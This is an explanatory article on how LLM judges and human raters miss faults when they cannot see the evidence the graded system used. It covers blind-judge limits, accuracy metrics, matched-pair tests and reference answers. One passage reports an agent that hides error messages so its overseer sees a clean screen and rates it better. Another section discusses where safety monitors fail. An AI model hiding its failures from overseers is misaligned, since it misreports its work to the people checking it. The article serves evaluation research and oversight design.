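# Grading AI outputs when the judge cannot see what the model saw

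## What the judge sees and what that prevents it from telling apart

AI systems produce far more text than people can check, so developers increasingly use one model to grade another. They give a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, an output and instructions on what counts as good, and it returns a score, a preference or a list of faults. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge. People can do the same job, so "judge" here means either a model or a person. The judge often can't see something the graded system had, such as a photograph, a contract or a page of search results, and therefore can't find some faults.

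Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a small case of this from RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which human annotators marked the errors. The answers come from retrieval-augmented assistants, which look up passages relevant to a question and then answer from them. A user had asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them. But the first passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, possibly rising to $400 or $500, so the annotators marked the reply as contradicting its source. Kumar and colleagues showed an LLM judge the reply alone in three separate runs, and each time it found nothing wrong. When they added the passages, the same judge flagged the reply and cited the price range.

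The passages here are the *evidence*. In general, evidence is everything the output should respect, such as an image, a document, the user's instructions, the results of tool calls, or a recording. The judge's *view* is the part of the evidence and the output that it receives. A *blind judge* sees the output without the evidence, with or without the question. An *informed judge* is the same judge with the evidence added.

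### What reaches the judge, and why the evidence often does not

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents the ordinary LLM judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing under evaluation, C is whatever context the designer supplies and ŷ is the verdict. Langfuse, which makes monitoring tools for LLM applications, lists the typical contents of a judge's prompt as a scoring rubric, the user's query, the output and an optional reference answer, prepared in advance as correct or acceptable. The list does not include retrieved passages. Databricks, which sells a data platform, offers one ready-made judge that compares a response with a supplied ground truth and another that checks it against the retrieved context, so a team's choice of judge also determines what the judge sees. A judge could see much more when evaluating an agent, a system that acts through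 software tools. Anthropic defines the transcript of an agent's attempt at a task as the complete record, including tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results, and a judge that reads only the final reply sees a small part of that record.

One reason to leave evidence out is cost. Attaching a 50,000-token document to each of 10,000 outputs adds 500 million input tokens. At the list prices Kumar and colleagues give, that costs $150 with their cheapest judge and $2,500 with their most expensive. Some judges read only text, so they work from a description of an image or recording. Human judges run short of time. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out that ChatGPT users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to replies that draw on web pages the users never saw. They expect such partial views to become the norm as tasks grow more complex.

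Some tests withhold the evidence from the judge by design. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of questions about pictures and video clips that people answer at a glance. The judge, Claude Opus 5, receives the question, the answer being graded, a human-written reference answer and a list of criteria, but not the picture. This looks sensible given the paper's results. When Claude Opus 5 took the test itself, it solved 30.5% of the tasks, compared with 93.1% for people, so its own reading of the picture would have been a poor guide to the right answer.

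That judge cannot see the picture, but it has information the contestant lacks. The same is true whenever a designer gives the judge an answer key. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human rights benchmark, the tested model must infer a person's hidden circumstances from a prompt, while the judge gets a full description of them and uses it to score the harm the model's advice could do. Solace, a software vendor, stores a grading reference with each test example and never gives it to the agent being evaluated. How well such a reference makes up for evidence the judge can't see depends on the task.

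Withholding material from the judge is also good practice when that material isn't evidence. *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian-language test of models against professional codes of ethics, withholds the labels its pipeline assigned to each case, because a judge that saw the target label could simply copy it.

### Lacking the evidence, the skill or the time

A judge with all three passages might still misread a price per square foot, a mistake that a more skilled judge could avoid. A competent person who has the passages but only twenty seconds to read them might never reach the relevant line, and more time or a shorter extract would help. The judge lacks the evidence only when the passages are absent, and then neither skill nor time can make up for it. These differences blur a little in practice, because a hurried reader doesn't see the evidence in whatever they skip.

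Experiments on AI oversight have often mixed up the judge's different handicaps, such as missing evidence and missing skill. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) separated these two by choice of task. In its reading-comprehension tasks, the models arguing before the judge had an article that the judge could not read. In its mathematics, logic and general-knowledge tasks, everyone saw the same question, and the judge's handicap was mostly that it was a weaker model. Debate, in which two systems argue for opposite answers, improved on the judge's unaided answer in the first group and gave mixed results in the second, so a finding about missing evidence does not necessarily apply to missing skill. Kenton and colleagues argue that the gap between judge and debaters should ideally come from differences in several capabilities, not only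 from missing information, because they expect systems more capable than people to differ from people in many ways. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) takes up that view and uses judges who lack expertise in the subject. For someone grading answers drawn from private documents, the main concern is missing information instead.

A missing instruction can also look like poor skill. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested models as safety monitors that had to decide whether a reply to one customer had leaked another customer's data. To tell, a monitor had to compare the reply with either a second run of the system under different private data or the value the system held on file. Monitors told to imagine the second run and compare averaged 50.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Monitors that received the true stored value but no rule for using it reached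 68.2%. With the value and an explicit rule, all six models in that test scored 100%. Six models on an artificial task is a narrow base, but these monitors scored well only when they had both the evidence and a rule for using it.

### The limit

Write *y* for an output and *w* for the situation it was produced in, including the evidence. Let *a*(*y*, *w*) be the correct verdict, acceptable or faulty, and *v*(*y*, *w*) the judge's view. Suppose two situations *w* and *w*′ give

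*v*(*y*, *w*) = *v*(*y*, *w*′), but *a*(*y*, *w*) ≠ *a*(*y*, *w*′).

A judge whose verdict depends only on what it sees must give the same verdict in two cases that look identical to it. If the cases deserve different verdicts, one of its verdicts will be wrong. A more intelligent judge would have the same problem, because the information that distinguishes the cases is missing from what it sees.

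In the second-floor case, *y* is the reply that the passages do not settle the cost. In situation *w* the passages contain no price, so the reply is correct and appropriately careful. In *w*′ the first passage gives $100 to $300 per square foot, so the reply is false. The blind judge sees the same reply in both situations, so it must either pass the false reply or flag the correct one. Flagging at random doesn't help, because a judge that flags this reply with probability *p* catches the error in *w*′ and wrongly flags the correct reply in *w* with the same probability. A more capable judge can do better only if it also sees the passages, which differ between the two situations.

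A *hidden failure* looks the same to the judge as a good output. Some hidden failures are accidental, as in the second-floor case, and others are created by the graded system itself. Lang and colleagues give the example of an agent that installs graphics drivers by typing commands and can redirect error messages away from the screen. A person who sees a clean screen cannot tell whether the agent left the system untouched or the installation failed and the agent hid the message. If that person interprets clean screens optimistically, the agent gets a better mark by hiding the error.

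Giving a judge more material doesn't help if the material lacks the information needed to settle the question. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that an audit record of an AI agent can answer a yes-or-no question only if the record's contents determine the true answer. Janssen imagines one agent that is allowed to read confidential deal documents and another that is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. A log shows a permitted read and a permitted message, and it would look identical whether or not the message drew on the documents. More entries of the same sort wouldn't settle the question, and neither would cryptographic proof that nobody altered the log. A recorded link from the document to the message, with each end labelled for what it is, could settle it. This is an argument about definitions, and Janssen has published a plan for testing it on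 expert panels but no results yet.

### Knowledge the judge brings, and evidence it can fetch

A judge can also use background knowledge. For example, it can flag an answer that names Lyon as the capital of France, even with no source to check. Strictly, this knowledge doesn't distinguish two situations that look the same to the judge, because it is the same in both, but it can make one of them improbable or rule it out.

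How much the judge's own knowledge helps depends on what the output asserts. A judge may well know that second-floor additions cost some hundreds of dollars per square foot, but the assistant made a claim about three particular passages, and general knowledge of building prices cannot establish what those passages contained. At most it might suggest that passages retrieved for such a question usually mention a price, and a judge that relied on that would also flag the assistant when it was right. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which studies the detection of fabricated content, has a blind judge rely on its own knowledge and reasoning. The judge looks for signs such as oddly specific details, conflict with well-known facts, false confidence and internal inconsistency, none of which appear in the second-floor reply.

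Background knowledge can even make a blind judge worse. On a set of short question-and-answer items, Kumar et al. found that a judge shown only the answer flagged 20% of correct answers. It flagged 54% when it also saw the question, and 15% when it had the supporting text. They suspect that the question led the judge to form its own answer and grade against that, but the prompts also differed in wording, so the cause is uncertain. You et al. raise a related concern that a judge that has to rely on its prior beliefs may penalise a valid approach it has never seen.

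Some judges can open files, run code or search the web, so what they see can change as they work. For them, the limit applies to whatever they have gathered by the time they decide.

### Counting a judge's errors

A judge can pass a faulty output or flag a good one, and a single score can easily hide which error it makes. *Recall* is the share of real failures that the judge flags. *Precision* is the share of its flags that mark real failures. A *false alarm* is a good output, or a good part of one, that the judge flags as faulty. *Balanced accuracy* averages the share of faulty items flagged and the share of good items left unflagged, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average. The counts below are invented and cover 200 answers, 40 of them faulty.

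| Judge | Faulty flagged (of 40) | Good flagged (of 160) | Recall | Precision | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 32 | 96 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Informed | 36 | 16 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | undefined | 0.80 | 0.50 |

On recall alone, the blind judge looks nearly as good as the informed one, but it gets there by flagging more than half of all outputs. Its plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is lower than that of a judge that never flags anything. Precision has a different weakness, because it changes with the share of faulty outputs even when the judge's behaviour stays the same. If only 20 of 400 answers were faulty and the informed judge's rates stayed the same, it would raise 18 correct flags and 38 false alarms, and its precision would drop from 0.69 to 0.32.

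For this reason, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend balanced accuracy for choosing a judge that will compare systems. They show that a judge multiplies the true difference between two systems' failure rates by a factor equal to its recall minus its false-alarm rate. In the table, that factor is 0.8 for the informed judge and 0.2 for the blind one. If one system fails 20% of the time and another 10%, the informed judge would report 26% and 18%, while the blind judge would report 64% and 62%, a gap that most teams would attribute to noise. Balanced accuracy weighs both kinds of error equally, which is not always what a user wants. Kumar and colleagues prioritize precision when a system will revise its work based on the errors the judge reports, since each false alarm may lead the system to damage something that was right.

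Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The judges' balanced accuracies were between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest but had almost no advantage without the document. Kumar and colleagues rightly call this a plateau across three models and not a proven ceiling, because a model that knew more about the subjects of the claims could do better without the document.

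A ceiling does exist, and Xu gives it in a form that covers partial as well as total blindness. Let *P*₀ be the distribution of views that good outputs produce and *P*₁ the distribution that faulty ones produce. For any judge that relies on the view,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(*P*₀, *P*₁),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The proof is short. Balanced accuracy equals ½ plus half the difference between the judge's flag rates on faulty and on good outputs, and flagging is itself an event, so that difference cannot exceed TV. If 30% of faulty answers contradict themselves, no good answer does, and the rest look exactly like good answers, then TV is 0.3 and no judge can beat 0.65. A judge stuck at 0.55 on such answers is wasting signal, and a better model or clearer instructions might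 recover it. The distance from 0.65 to 1 is beyond any judge until someone widens the view.

When every faulty output looks like a good one, TV is zero and the judge can do no better than chance, as with the two second-floor situations taken by themselves. This is rarely true of a whole collection of outputs. Xu warns against confusing this case with one where no single view proves a fault, because faulty and good outputs can still differ on average. If this assistant were usually wrong when it said that its passages gave no answer, a blind judge could score well above chance by flagging every such reply, but it would also flag the ones that were true.

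## How to find and measure the failures a judge cannot see

A team can work out much of what its judge will miss before it runs the judge at all. The work goes in this order:

1. List what the system saw and did: its instructions, the question, any documents or images, its searches and other tool calls, and what those returned.
2. List what the judge sees, working from the finished prompt that reaches it and not from a plan of what the prompt should contain.
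3. List the failures that would matter to the people who use the output.
4. For each failure, write out what the judge would receive if it happened, and ask whether a good output could have given the judge exactly the same thing.
5. Test those predictions on pairs of outputs, one faulty and one good, that are alike in everything else.

### Predicting what the judge will miss

In an invented example, a company's assistant answers questions about the travel policy. Its instructions tell it to check first whether the person asking is an employee or a contractor, because contractors have a lower limit. Someone asks how much a hotel in Oslo may cost, and the assistant replies, "Up to $240 a night, under section 4.2." The judge sees only the question and the reply.

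| Failure | What went wrong | When a good reply would look the same | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction of the evidence | Section 4.2 sets the limit at $180 | Section 4.2 sets the limit at $240 | Section 4.2 |
| Invented evidence | The policy has no section 4.2 | Section 4.2 exists and sets the limit at $240 | The policy's list of sections |
| Right answer reached without the evidence | The limit is $240, but the assistant never opened the policy | The assistant opened the policy and read the limit | The record of its searches |
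| Skipped step | The assistant never checked who was asking, and the person happened to be an employee | The assistant checked | The record of its steps |
| Omission | Section 4.2 also requires a manager's approval above $200 | Section 4.2 has no such rule | The whole of section 4.2 |

All five failures are hidden from this judge, but they need different remedies. Giving the judge the policy would expose the wrong limit, the invented section and the missing approval rule. It would not expose the lucky guess or the skipped check, because in both cases the reply agrees with the policy. Only a record of the assistant's steps would reveal those. A team might reasonably ignore a lucky guess if it cares only about this one reply, but not if it wants to know how the assistant will do on the next question. Some researchers test image models with the picture blanked out for the same reason.

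Telling a blind judge to examine the reply more closely is unlikely to help it find contradictions with the source. Kumar and colleagues tried a version of this on the RAGTruth answers by adding a detector for statements within an answer that conflicted with each other. The blind judge's recall fell from 65% to 30%, and its false complaints fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer. The answers contradicted their sources but were internally consistent, so the detector had little to find.

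Omissions are hard to detect even for a judge that has the evidence, because it has to notice something that isn't there. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studies judges of AI-written clinical notes and reports that five families of remedies failed to restore detection of omissions in single notes. A team that cares about omissions probably shouldn't assume that giving the judge the source will solve the problem.

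The list should also include false alarms. Even if the Oslo limit really is $240, a judge that can't confirm the figure, or finds it generous, may flag the reply. False alarms can be a bigger problem than missed errors. On 632 sentences from news summaries, Kumar and colleagues' judge flagged 93% of the sentences with errors and 80% of the correct ones when it couldn't see the news article. With the article, it flagged 84% and 31% respectively. The article helped only by reducing false alarms, so a team that measured only recall would have concluded that it made the judge worse.

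### Testing the prediction on matched pairs

There are two ways to build a pair. The first is to keep the reply and change the evidence, so that "up to $240" is right under one policy and wrong under another. A blind judge then receives the same input twice, so any consistent difference between its verdicts means that something else, such as a file name or a label, is leaking into its prompt. The second is to keep the evidence and edit the reply. The judge's inputs then differ, so it can give the right verdicts without seeing the evidence. For example, if the policy says $180 and the faulty reply says $240, a blind judge that favors lower amounts will appear to catch the error. Adding pairs where the policy says $240 and the faulty reply says $180 would reveal this bias.

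*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives the measure to compute on such pairs, *paired discrimination*, which is the judge's flag rate on faulty outputs minus its flag rate on the matching good outputs. If a judge flags 30 of 50 faulty outputs and 28 of the 50 matching good ones, its recall is 60% but its paired discrimination is only 4 points (60% minus 56%). Recall alone would make this judge look mediocre but usable, even though it flags good outputs almost as often as faulty ones.

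Even the 4-point difference may be luck, and only the pairs on which the two verdicts differ help to test that. Suppose the judge flagged only the faulty output in six pairs, only the good one in four, and treated both outputs alike in the other 40. McNemar's test compares the six-to-four split with ten tosses of a fair coin, which come out at least that uneven about three-quarters of the time. Fifty pairs are enough to show that a judge is useless or very good, but not to tell two middling judges apart.

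A judge's expected paired discrimination on a hidden failure is zero, whatever its recall. Mohammadi planted faults in simulated customer-service runs and tested a judge that read only the request and the reply. On four kinds of fault that never reached the reply, the judge's recall was 34% to 76%, but its paired discrimination was exactly zero.

Subtracting the false-alarm rate on an unmatched set of good outputs can make a judge seem able to detect errors when it can't. For example, a judge might flag 70% of replies saying "the policy does not cover this" and 10% of all other replies, regardless of whether they are right. If 40 of the 50 faulty outputs are replies of that kind and only 10 of the 50 good ones are, the judge will flag about 29 faulty outputs (58%) and 11 good ones (22%), a gap of 36 points. Pairing each faulty output with a good one of the same kind brings the gap to zero.

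*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* uses "paired discrimination" in a second sense, for the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below its clean twin. Ties count as half, so chance is 0.5, and the judge with 30 and 28 flags would get 0.52. A judge that gives scores can do well on this measure and still be useless in practice. If it gives every clean note 8.9 and every flawed one 8.7, it orders every pair correctly, but a team that flags anything under 7 will never catch a flawed note. The study therefore also measures detection on one note at a time. It calls detection usable only when the flag rate on flawed notes beats the false-alarm rate by more than chance and false alarms are at 10% or below.

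### Controls that catch a judge's shortcuts

A judge can also beat its false-alarm rate for the wrong reason. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, built a test around one error, citing a document that a later one has replaced. Their material is the index of RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards, which records which RFC replaced which and when. Each question asks which document specifies some topic as of a given date. For each of 48 replacements they wrote a faulty answer, which cites the old document after its replacement, and three correct answers that resemble it:

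- an answer that cites the new document;
- the faulty answer again, word for word, with a date before the replacement existed;
- an answer that cites an older document from a different pair, which a newer one updated but did not replace.

A judge that objects to anything old will catch every fault but fail on the answers with changed dates. A judge that objects whenever a newer document exists on the same subject will fail on the updated documents. Both would have perfect recall without checking whether the cited document was still in force. Shah and colleagues found a judge of the first kind in their pilot, where an open model with 32 billion parameters flagged almost every old citation whatever its date. The four judges in their main experiment passed nearly all the answers with changed dates.

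They also scored the judge's reasons. A fault counted as caught only if the judge named the cited document and said that it had been replaced. A judge that rejected the answer for another reason, such as a content error, got no credit.

Shah and colleagues' third control was weaker than they had intended. They had matched the updated documents to the replaced ones on title, date and abstract length, but not on how much the abstracts overlapped. A new RFC that replaces an old one with a near-identical title usually repeats much of the old abstract (the median similarity was 0.80 out of 1), while an RFC that only updates another does not (0.17). A judge could therefore tell the two apart by the similarity of the abstracts, without knowing which document replaces which, and an unplanned analysis suggests that the judges did use similarity. Shah and colleagues noticed the imbalance only after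 the runs. Anyone building matched pairs should expect similar imbalances, and should compare the two sides on every feature they can measure before running the judge.

### Measuring what the evidence adds

Matched pairs show whether a judge can tell good outputs from bad ones. If it can't, a team has to run the same judge again with the missing evidence to find out whether that is the reason. If the informed judge does no better, the problem is its skill, its instructions, or evidence that is too long for it to use.

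Kumar and colleagues ran the largest version of this comparison discussed here. They used seven public datasets, covering answers drawn from retrieved passages, translations, news summaries, instruction following, question answering and dialogue, claim checking, and arithmetic. Each dataset has ground truth from human labels, an answer key or a checking program. The judge graded the same outputs blind and informed on every dataset except arithmetic, which was used only for experiments on revision. The prompts for the two conditions differed only in the block holding the evidence. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded each output three times in each condition.

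What the "blind" judge could see varied by task. In question answering, it still saw the question. In instruction following, the instruction is itself the evidence, so it was withheld, and the judge saw the response and a list of the kinds of constraint the response might have broken. The size of the gain is therefore hard to compare across datasets.

Before the runs, the researchers wrote down 37 predictions containing 83 clauses, each with a numerical threshold. Of the 81 clauses tested, 32 met their threshold and 50 went in the predicted direction. Broad predictions, such as that informed judges would beat blind ones, mostly held, but most of the precise quantities derived from theory did not. Publishing 49 misses is a point in the study's favour. But the predictions are recorded in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so nobody else can confirm that they came first. All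 three authors also work for a company, Hosho.

The more serious weakness is in the scoring. When a judge writes its complaints in free text, each complaint must be checked against the error that a human annotator marked. Kumar and colleagues used a small language model for this check, and measured recall on RAGTruth rose from 65% without the evidence to 91% with it. They also tried a mechanical rule that credits a complaint if it quotes text overlapping the marked error. Under that rule, the judge scored 95% without the evidence and 92% with it, so whether the evidence appears to help depends on the scoring method. The most likely explanation is that a judge without the evidence quotes so much of each answer that it overlaps most errors by chance. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring the judge's reason.

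Some checks support the language model's decisions. When Kumar and colleagues gave it complaints paired with errors from unrelated answers, it wrongly credited 3 of 598. A second model agreed with it on 92% of the blind judge's complaints and 96% of the informed judge's. But no person read any of the decisions, and both models could make the same mistake.

The results that don't need this step are therefore stronger evidence. RAGTruth's own scoring method counts the characters a judge marks as wrong and combines precision and recall into F1, which runs from 0 to 1. Three judges scored 0.19 to 0.22 blind and 0.34 to 0.48 informed. They marked 73% to 80% of the text of error-free answers as wrong when blind, and 25% to 57% when informed. Together with the claim-checking results, these make the basic finding hard to doubt. But many of the more detailed results, including those on how to present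 the evidence, come from a single run on one dataset with one family of judge.

### Whether the location of the proof predicts the gain

The procedure is based on the assumption that a judge needs the evidence most when the proof of an error lies outside the output. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 49 categories of error from four of their datasets. Before scoring, they used each category's definition to code where the proof would be found. A grammatical slip is visible in the output alone, while spotting a mistranslation requires the original sentence. They then measured how much giving the judge the evidence raised its recall in each category.

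The evidence lowered recall by 0.10 on average when the proof was entirely in the text and raised it by 0.21 when the proof was entirely outside the text. The rank correlation between the code and the gain in recall was 0.646, which is fairly strong and in the expected direction. A rank correlation of 1 means two orderings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The correlation is also fragile. Without the translations from English into German and Russian, it drops to 0.578, below the threshold of 0.6 set beforehand. Those two sets were unusual because showing the judge the English original lowered its overall recall by 7 and 11 points. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the original made the judge focus on whether the meaning had carried over into a language it reads less well than English, but they tested this with only one family of judge. The significance test treats the 49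 categories as independent, although categories from the same dataset share texts, annotators and a scoring method. The gains measure only recall, so they don't include any change in false alarms.

So the location of the proof is a reasonable guide to which failures to test first, but it can't replace the test. The figure of 0.21 is not an estimate of how much the evidence will add for a particular kind of error.

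### Raters who are as blind as the judge

Teams often validate a judge by showing that people agree with it. If those people saw only what the judge saw, they can't detect the failures hidden from it either, and high agreement shows only that the judge grades that material much as a person would.

Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, tested models that describe video clips with sound. Their judge, a text-only model, compared each description with two reference captions, one for the picture and one for the sound. To validate the judge, they had two graduate students score 200 descriptions from the same texts. The students did not watch the clips, for consistency with the judge. Their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.816 for sound and 0.732 for pictures. These are good correlations for a comparison of texts, but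 if a dog barks in a clip and the reference caption leaves it out, the judge and both students might well mark down a description that correctly mentions the bark. Their shared error would raise the correlation.

*A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (Chandra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that read labels with people who heard the recordings. A panel of three models graded descriptions of how a person speaks, using written labels for each recording, such as the speaker's accent, pitch and emotion. Thirteen listeners heard the recordings without seeing the labels and chose the better of two descriptions for each of 100 clips. The panel had a preference on 99 of the pairs, and the majority of listeners agreed with it on 85.9% of those (a kappa of 0.717, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was 93.3% when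 the panel's scores for the two descriptions differed most and 73.3% when they were almost equal, though the lower figure comes from only 15 pairs.

This is much better evidence than a higher correlation from raters who saw only the captions, because the listeners could have contradicted the labels and mostly did not. But pairs of listeners agreed only 67.3% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so the majority vote is a rough standard. The listeners also only chose between two descriptions, which can't show that the winner is accurate because both may be wrong. The study supports using the panel to rank systems, but it gives weaker support for the panel's counts of invented details.

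Showing auditors the evidence doesn't help if their task doesn't require them to use it. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked models about odd pictures, such as ice cream in a microwave, and a judge compared each answer with a designated correct one. One author then audited 719 of the judge's decisions with the picture in view, and accepted 718. But the auditor was asked only to decide whether the judge had correctly compared the two answers. Another model had written the designated answers, and Lai and Huang acknowledge that the audit did not check whether they were true of the pictures. An auditor who answered each question from the picture before seeing the designated answer or the verdict would have tested both the judge and the designated answers.

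## Grading against a reference answer

The simplest way to help a judge that can't see the evidence is to give it a reference answer. The judge can then compare the output with that answer without looking at the photograph or the contract. This works very well on some tasks and backfires on others, depending mainly on how many different answers are acceptable.

### From reference to verdict

Reference answers vary widely in how carefully they are written. For their benchmark of questions about pictures and clips, Guo and colleagues had a trained annotator write each question together with its reference answer. Each task then went through three rounds of review, and a reviewer in any round could send it back or drop it. Of 3,466 tasks, 522 remained. The chatbot test MT-Bench, by contrast, used unfiltered references written by a language model. *No Free Labels* (2025), a study of how references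 affect LLM judges, notes that many of them were wrong.

A judge can also write its own reference, but *No Free Labels* found that this brought judges closer to human graders only on questions the judges could already answer. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judges that graded against their own answers did better when those answers were right and worse when they were wrong, since a correct answer looks like a mistake when compared with a wrong reference.

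The judge also needs to know what to do when the output and the reference differ. OpenAI wrote a grading prompt for its SimpleQA benchmark that covers this. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) calls that prompt the de facto standard for question answering. Under it, an answer is correct if it contains all the important information in the reference and contradicts none of it. Hedging and extra details are allowed. If the reference is "120k", then "124k" is correct, "113k" is incorrect and "around 100k" counts as not attempted.

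That prompt has no rule for a judge that thinks the reference is wrong. The prompts in *No Free Labels* include the rule "The reference answer is always correct." The study's human annotators had a more useful rule. They had to grade as if the reference were right but note any error they found in it. They also had to mark an answer incorrect if it reached the right conclusion by steps that disagreed with the reference.

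Partial credit needs its own rules. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) have the judge fill in a form, which a program converts to a score between 0 and 1. An answer that matches the reference gets 1, and one that offers several candidates gets 0.25. An answer with only some of the requested items gets 0.6 if a short note of retrieved facts doesn't settle the matter. A false statement about what was asked multiplies the score by 0.25. The final score is 90% this result and 10% the judge's estimate of the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer. For example, an answer that names only one of a company's two founders would get 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.59 if the judge's estimate were 0.5. Feng and colleagues chose the values by hand, but 729 alternative sets of values gave nearly the same accuracy.

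Without such rules, even experts can disagree widely. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), one answer to a Thai bar exam question reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive provision. Three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8. Three LLM judges gave it 5.5 to 6, which is close to the examiners' average but not to any one examiner's mark. Telling the judge to be strict does not solve this. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026), a short "strict grader" preamble badly distorted the marks that 14 of 17 open-weight models gave on university exams. The instruction "never give partial credit" by itself made two of three models stop grading altogether.

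A rubric lists what any good answer must contain, whereas a reference is one example of a good answer. Guo and colleagues' annotators split the references for the 522 tasks into 723 requirements that can be checked separately. The judge marks each of a task's requirements as met or unmet, and an answer must meet all of them to pass.

Suppose the travel policy from the earlier example limits Oslo hotels to $240 a night and requires a manager's approval above $200. The reference might be "Up to $240, with a manager's approval above $200", and the rubric would list the limit and the approval rule as two requirements. Now suppose the assistant gives both and adds that the limit excludes breakfast. A judge using the rubric would pass that reply, but a judge comparing it with the reference might well count the breakfast remark as made up. Neither judge knows whether the remark is true, because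 neither has the policy.

### When a reference helps and when it misleads

Kumar and colleagues tested references on two kinds of task and got opposite results. In one, the judge checked sentences from the news summaries discussed earlier, which came from the FRANK dataset. The reference was the human-written summary that FRANK includes for each article. In the other, the judge checked replies from HaluEval QA, where each question has one correct answer and comes with a correct reply and an invented one.

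| What the judge was given | News summaries: balanced accuracy | News summaries: false alarms | Single-answer questions: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 80% | 0.645 |
| Source | 0.769 | 31% | 0.852 |
| Reference | 0.552 | 85% | 0.919 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 70% | 0.903 |

On the news summaries, a judge given only the reference did no better than one given nothing, and the small rise in false alarms may be noise. Adding the reference to the article clearly made the grading worse. The judge caught more of the real errors (93% against 84%), but it also flagged more than twice as many correct sentences. On the single-answer questions, the reference helped the judge more than the source did.

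Kumar and colleagues' explanation is convincing. Once a judge knows the one correct answer to a question, it can reject any other answer without seeing the source. But two good summaries of the same article can select different facts, so the judge flags a true sentence if the reference summary doesn't support it. The limit on blind judges still applies, because articles that differ on a fact the reference omits can share the same reference summary.

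They also offer an explanation, which they label a guess, for why the judge did so badly when given both the article and the reference. Comparing two short summaries is easier than checking a sentence against an article, which requires finding the relevant passage first, so the judge may have relied on comparing the summaries. They measured only that the false-alarm rate with both texts was closer to the rate with the reference alone than to the rate with the article alone. The same would happen if the judge often required support from both texts.

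The news result held up in two further runs, but it comes from one judge and one dataset. The question-answering result was exploratory, though it also held up in two repeats. Part of the reference's advantage in question answering arises because correct replies repeat the reference, which makes them easy to pass. The judge's false-alarm rate was only 4.4%. Recall is a fairer comparison, and there the reference beat the source by much less, 88% to 85%.

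References can still help on open-ended tasks. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 11 open models to judge which of two responses to an instruction was better. The judges agreed with people's choices 73.7% of the time without a reference and 79.1% with one. GPT-4o wrote the references for most of the test sets. The improvement depended on telling the judge how to use the reference. Two earlier prompts that included a reference but little guidance on using it reached only 74.0% and 74.8%.

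This is consistent with the news result. When a judge compares two responses, a gap in the reference may count against both equally. The judges were also weaker models than GPT-4o, so the references probably made up for the judges' lack of skill more than for missing evidence.

### Correct answers that the reference leaves out

When a judge grades short factual answers using only references, most of its errors are rejections of correct answers. On 624 answers, Feng and colleagues found that such a judge wrongly rejected 66 and wrongly accepted 5, mostly because the lists of accepted answers were incomplete. In a fresh sample from a public dataset, they estimated that about 30% of the answers marked wrong by the dataset's reference-based labels were correct, while about 4% of those marked right were wrong. A match is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker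 evidence that it is wrong.

Their own grader accepts an answer that matches a reference and otherwise checks it against a note of facts from Wikipedia. It retrieves those facts using only the question, so that the answer can't influence the evidence. Its balanced error, the average of its errors on correct and on incorrect answers, was 0.077, against 0.112 for the best judge that had only the references. All of the improvement came from answers that matched no reference, and plain comparison did better on the rest. The grader's lead in balanced error also disappeared when another model did the judging, so the general approach has better support than this tool.

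Some questions have several readings, and a single reference answer covers only one. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) gives the example "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", which was annotated as asking who played the girl in the 2003 film. A model replied that the boy and girl have no names, which correctly answers a more obvious reading. The judge ignored the reference and passed the reply. The study counts this as the judge's one error in 30 checked verdicts, but a user who wanted to know about the characters would have accepted the reply too.

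Longer answers have the same problem that appeared in the news summaries. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested systems that answer questions about Korean statutes, using official answers as references. When the official answer was brief, the judge tended to penalise replies that gave more specific detail. Its false-negative rate, meaning good replies rejected, was 10.80%. It also passed vague replies that failed to name a necessary body, such as the Ministry of National Defense. A prompt can make the judge's bias against extra detail worse. Shi and colleagues' prompt discourages content beyond the reference, which is reasonable when the aim is a brief answer but risky when extra detail is useful.

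### Right answers with false support

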